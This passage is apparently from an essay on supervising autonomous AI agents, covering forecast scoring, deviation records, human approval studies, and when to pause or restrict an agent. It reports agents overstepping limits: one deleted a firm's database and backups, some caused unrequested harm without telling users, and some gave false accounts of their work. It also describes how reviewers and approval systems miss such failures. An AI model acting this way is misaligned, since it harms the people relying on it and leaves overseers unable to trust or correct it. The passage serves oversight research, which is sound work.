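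The backup schedule is harder to classify because the description "changed a backup schedule" fits both trivial and irreversible changes. If the agent only moved the nightly backup from midnight to 3 a.m., the change is trivial and easy to reverse. But if the new schedule keeps copies for 7 days instead of 90, the system may already have deleted the older ones. Restoring the old schedule wouldn't bring them back, so the change belongs in the last row of the table. The principal has to check which copies still exist.

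An unlisted action with lasting effects doesn't prove that an agent has bad intentions. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent that misinterpreted a routine task and deleted a rental-software company's live database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had access to systems it didn't need for the task, and the hosting service let one command delete the data and the backups without confirmation. The 51% in the table is likewise the chance of any serious problem, including an honest mistake.

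The weights are only as accurate as the rates used to set them. If the agent took lasting unlisted actions in 10% of ordinary periods instead of 2%, the 51% would fall to 17%. The principal can improve the estimates by recording what each investigation finds. Setting the weights before the period starts also helps guard against hindsight bias.

### What a clean record leaves out

With the same illustrative rates, a period with no deviations lowers the probability of a serious problem from 5% to about 1.3%. This reduction applies only to problems that make deviations more likely, and not all serious problems do.

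One such problem is a harm that nobody asked the agent to forecast. The cloud agent made forecasts about the bill, outages, the 40 jobs and its own spending. If it had copied customer records to a country where the firm isn't allowed to store them, all four forecasts could still have come true.

Agents don't always raise such harms themselves. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents refused a harmful task when the instructions stated the harm, but often carried it out when the evidence appeared only on the screen. They caused the harm without telling the user in 14.5% to 76.7% of runs, depending on the condition. In less than 2% of runs, they caused it but told the user. When the decisive fact was in an email that the task didn't require, agents opened the email in at most 6% of runs. The agent stopped in eight of the nine runs in which it opened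 the email. A principal can therefore reduce the risk by naming the harms that matter and asking the agent to check for each one before it acts.

Other harms appear only after the review. Cheaper servers may run well for two weeks and then fail under the Christmas rush. The principal can ask for some forecasts that come due after the review, such as whether the new servers will get through December without a long outage, and score them then.

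The agent may also pursue a mistaken goal exactly as stated. Suppose the cloud agent decides that old backups are a waste of money. Its plan is to list all backups more than 30 days old, delete them and confirm the saving. It makes three forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storage bill falls by at least $400 a month | 95% | It did | 0.0025 |
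| No outage lasts over ten minutes | 99% | None did | 0.0001 |
| The deletion is finished by day 3 | 90% | It was | 0.01 |

The agent carries out every step, so its plan compliance is a perfect 1, and its mean Brier score is 0.004. Two months later, the tax office asks for last year's invoices, and the only copies were in the deleted backups. The agent got its best scores in the period when it did the most harm, and the record shows no fault because the mistake was in the plan itself.

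A longer record doesn't remove this difficulty. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in ordinary patients. Some new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The researchers construct two models of the world that both fit everything the AI has done so far, but under which opposite treatments are best for these patients. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

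Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a decision, mainly when the new situation resembles ones that were common before. They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone how much harm an AI believes its decisions cause. For example, a cloud agent that considers old backups worthless and one that considers them vital could have identical records until someone asks them to cut storage costs. The proofs assume that an AI always chooses what it thinks best. Real agents may not, but a less consistent agent would hardly be easier to predict.

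### Would the principal notice the mistake in time?

One could reply that the backup example shows the value of an advance statement. The agent announced the deletion before it acted, so the principal had a chance to object. Without the statement, the firm would have learned of the deletion too late to stop it.

That chance depends first on what the agent wrote. "Delete all backups more than 30 days old" exposes the mistake much better than "optimise storage". A forecast of the harm, such as a 30% chance that someone will need one of the deleted files within a year, would be better still. The agent must also wait for an answer before it deletes anything, and whoever reads the statement must know that the firm needs the files.

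Stating the consequence seems to help reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent put the raw invoices into the file it proposed to send. Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

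| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because the margin of error ran from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The statements were also correct and came from a separate monitor that never read the agent's account, whereas an agent that doesn't realise the firm needs its backups can't warn the principal about losing them.

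People often miss the flaws in a plausible plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Half of the plans had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, intervene while the agent worked, do both, or do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. In each group, 75% to 97% judged the sound plans correctly, compared with 3% to 27% for the flawed ones.

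Some of that trust was reasonable. The flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still led to the right result at least 72% of the time for people who couldn't edit it. But the plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them unless someone edited the plan, yet at most 20% of the people who couldn't edit it distrusted it. Editing improved that plan slightly but made the three sound plans slightly worse on average.

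A sensible-looking process can also make people accept a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often called the agent's process "reasonable". Participants found the fewest errors when a flowchart summarised the agent's steps, and the most when the screen listed the task's requirements. A new design based on these results helped people find errors faster but made little difference to their accuracy. Users of the new design who missed an error were more confident in the agent than users of the old design.

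Evidence on confidence figures is mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people avoided following 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions when shown its probability, compared with 16.2% when shown a written explanation. They also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions when shown the probability (75.8% against 84.2%). *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the AI's uncertainty about individual words made people agree with it more but did not help them detect errors. Marking its uncertainty about the relations within an answer made them check fewer outside sources. A single figure for the whole answer, the format closest to a forecast in an advance statement, made people less confident in their own final answers.

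A run of good results may make reviewers less careful. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they failed. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, but on this evidence a principal seems most likely to approve deleting the backups after several good check-ins.

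### What should the principal do next?

A response is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose a serious problem would cost the firm $20,000, a close reading of the logs costs $2,000 and a pause costs $8,000. A response that would prevent the whole loss is worth up to $1,500 after an ordinary deviation, $4,800 after a skipped approval and $10,300 after an unlisted action with lasting effects. The firm should therefore ask a question in the first case, read the logs in the second and pause the work in the third. If a serious problem would cost $1 million, even the 1.3% chance that remains after a period with no deviations would mean an expected loss of about $13,000. A pause would always be worthwhile, so the firm should restrict the agent before it starts.

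Asking the agent about a deviation takes little effort, but the principal should compare the answer with the log, since agents sometimes give false accounts of their work. If the cloud agent says that the database team never replied, the log should contain a request to that team. A specific question makes the log easier to search. The agent's displayed reasoning may not show whether the answer is true, and several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped such reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention.

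The principal should also examine a random sample of clean periods, because a mistaken goal or an unforecast harm may not cause a deviation. These checks also improve estimates of how often each kind of deviation occurs in ordinary periods.

A narrower mandate suits an agent that does good work but oversteps in one area. After the skipped approval, the firm could let the cloud agent keep moving test batches but remove its access to the database jobs until the team agrees. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends logging and later checks for low-risk steps, and a preview or explicit approval for actions such as payments and deletions.

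Removing access is safer than telling the agent to ask first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group than among people who had no rules and decided each case separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue, the habit of confirming requests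 without reading them, as a central weakness of systems that ask for approval.

The principal is justified in pausing an agent when waiting could make the damage worse, even if the cause isn't yet known. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. The supervisors often stopped an agent that did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't identified. If the cloud agent's new schedule is deleting old backups every night, the principal should stop the deletions before asking for an explanation.
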